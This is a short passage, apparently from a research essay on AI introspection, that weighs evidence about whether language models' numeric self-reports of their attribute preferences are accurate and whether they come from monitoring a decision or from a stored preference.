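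This evidence concerns how a model produces the content of a true report, a number for each attribute, rather than how it judges someone else's claim. The researcher doesn't need to understand the report, which could be useful if nobody can check what a model says. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score for one model wouldn't show that its report was wrong. All the accurate models were built on the later version and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the main comparison can't fully separate accuracy from other effects of longer training.

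A shared cause also doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' requirement. As with the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained, the reports may come from a stored preference, such as Prometheus's dislike of noise, rather than from monitoring a decision. Such a report would still be true for the right reason, because the same stored preference produced the choice.
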